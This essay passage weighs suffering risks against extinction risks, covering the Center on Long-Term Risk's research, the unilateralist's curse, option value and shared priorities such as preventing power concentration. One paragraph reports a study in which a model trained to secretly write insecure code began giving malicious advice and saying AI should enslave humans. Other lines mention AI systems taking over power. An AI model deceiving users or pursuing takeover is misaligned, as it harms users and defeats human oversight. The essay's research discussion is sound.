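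S-risks are neglected. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 to meet its budget and hire a handful of people. But a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it.

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk because he had come to something like this view. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explained that he had become increasingly convinced that we are "clueless" about whether attempts to reduce s-risks increase or decrease total suffering. For six years he had thought that reducing s-risks was the most important work in the world. The other researchers on the conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but remained convinced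 that the work should continue.

MacAskill cites the announcement when he explains why he gives s-risks lower priority. But Clifton also thought it plausible that we are clueless about attempts to improve total welfare in general. If so, the objection also applies to preventing extinction and to making good futures better. Clifton moved partly into funding animal welfare work, but wasn't sure this avoided the problem.

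A later paper by Clifton and three colleagues, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, proposes that we set aside the consequences we are clueless about and base our decisions on the rest. It concludes that this favours helping people and animals in the near term over trying to improve the distant future. Someone who accepts this conclusion has little reason to base a choice between extinction and s-risks on what would happen over billions of years.

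The Center's current work shows how an attempt to reduce s-risks could backfire. One of its two main programmes concerns bargaining between powerful AI systems. Its researchers want such systems to adopt "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how they bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two systems might agree to settle on something less destructive than a fight if their demands are incompatible. But a system may demand more if it expects disagreement to do less damage. The researchers are studying when this would happen, and when promoting such agreements might make systems less likely to use them.

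The other programme studies how language models acquire malicious traits such as spitefulness and sadism. In one experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. Some of the Center's researchers later helped develop a partial remedy, in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training and then leave the request out when people use the model. This makes the model less likely to show the behaviour generally, but a 2026 study on the same page found that requests similar to the one used in training could still bring it out.

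We can test interventions like these on existing models, which is an advantage over guessing about civilisations in the distant future. It is much harder to know whether making a model less spiteful today will make a terrible future less likely. The Center also has a small programme called "strategic readiness" to work out when an intervention is safe enough to use.

Even supporters of s-risk work accept that it may not deserve priority. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* (2025), an invitation to a fellowship on the subject, says it is legitimate to conclude that s-risks are too unlikely or too hard to reduce. It also raises the possibility that some of the more speculative scenarios rely on tiny probabilities of fantastic outcomes. The reliability model has the same weakness. If *b* is a million and *g* is 0.1, a future is worse than extinction on average even if the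 judgment has only a one in a million chance of being right. Nobody can estimate a chance that small from surveys of patients or the testimony of refugees.

### Acting on the judgment

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* recommends working to improve the future in case humanity survives. It explicitly rejects the conclusion that we should make extinction more likely, which may seem to follow if the average survivable future is worse than extinction. Some people fear that somebody powerful will reach that conclusion.

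An attempt to cause extinction would probably fail, because humanity is hard to wipe out. It could still kill billions of people and leave the survivors poorer, more frightened and readier to accept a dictator. Someone who wanted to prevent a terrible future might therefore make one more likely, and would also discredit everyone else trying to reduce suffering.

Judging one outcome better than another doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring it about. A doctor who thinks a patient would be better off dead may not kill her against her will. It would be at least as wrong to kill eight billion people on the theory that their descendants' future would be worse than extinction.

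Most people think extinction would be bad, and people with unusual values have good reason to cooperate with that majority. They can expect to be stopped if they threaten what everyone else cares about most, but will find plenty of allies for proposals to prevent torture.

The unreliability of these judgments is a reason not to act on them unilaterally. Suppose 100 people independently consider whether humanity should end, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it should. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one person can act for everybody, whoever acts is likely to have made the largest error.

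Moral uncertainty provides only limited protection against choosing extinction to prevent suffering. Someone who is 70 per cent confident in a suffering-focused view still thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is wrong, which should make her hesitate to prevent every future happy life. But if she multiplies her confidence in each view by the stakes under that view, the one with the largest stakes can determine her choice, and that could be the one that gives suffering enormous weight. Uncertainty protects humanity better if she treats it as a reason to avoid irreversible acts that almost everyone else thinks monstrous.

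In 2014, MacAskill defended reducing extinction risk by appealing to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. If humanity survives and later learns that its future will be bad, it can still decide not to continue, whereas extinction is irreversible. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis in philosophy, argues against relying on this benefit.

In the example with a tyranny at −90, survival was worth 0 on average. If people could avoid half of the tyranny's harm by ending it early, survival would be worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. But the victims of a permanent tyranny can't end it, and the ruler may not want to, so option value is lowest in the futures where people would need it most. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who favour preventing extinction, also consider the argument from option value weak. Option value is a better reason not to destroy humanity now,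 while people can still learn more and change course.

### Work that serves both goals

People who disagree about whether to prioritize extinction risks or suffering risks can often support the same projects. In *jackva's quick takes*, the forum user jackva argued that publicly debating the choice was of little use because few projects clearly help with one and not the other. He also thought that talk of trading extinction against other risks would alienate most people who want to do good. In a *Discussion Thread* on the same question, another user pointed out that much policy work on global catastrophes deals with many threats at once, including some that wouldn't kill everyone.

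Preventing small groups from seizing power with AI is probably the clearest shared goal. It makes a permanent tyranny less likely and may also reduce the risk of extinction. One of Hutchinson's readers suggested that a dictator might hand more and more control to an AI system to stay in power, which would make it easier for the system to take over. Hutchinson mentions protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which would help people find out about several of the largest risks in time, and pausing AI development, which would give the world longer to prepare.

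Concentration of power still gets much less attention than misaligned AI. MacAskill estimated that AI safety had ten to a hundred times as much money and skilled labour as efforts to prevent extreme concentration of power. When he surveyed participants at a meeting on existential security in February 2026, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first among nine priorities, ahead of misaligned AI, and ranked biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, so the ranking is weak evidence of the views of the field as a whole.

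Making AI systems less spiteful and less willing to carry out threats also serves both goals, since a malicious system could kill people or make them suffer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans*, many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI safety researchers and the leading AI companies. Work that only makes AI obedient less clearly serves both goals. It reduces the chance that AI takes over, but it could also give a cruel ruler AI that more reliably follows orders.

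Other projects mainly reduce one of the two risks. Stockpiles of protective equipment could save humanity from an engineered plague, but they wouldn't make its later institutions any kinder. Research on how AI systems make threats could prevent terrible suffering without reducing the risk of a plague. People who care most about suffering could agree not to obstruct work like the stockpiles, and people who care most about survival could support work like the threat research when doing so takes few resources.
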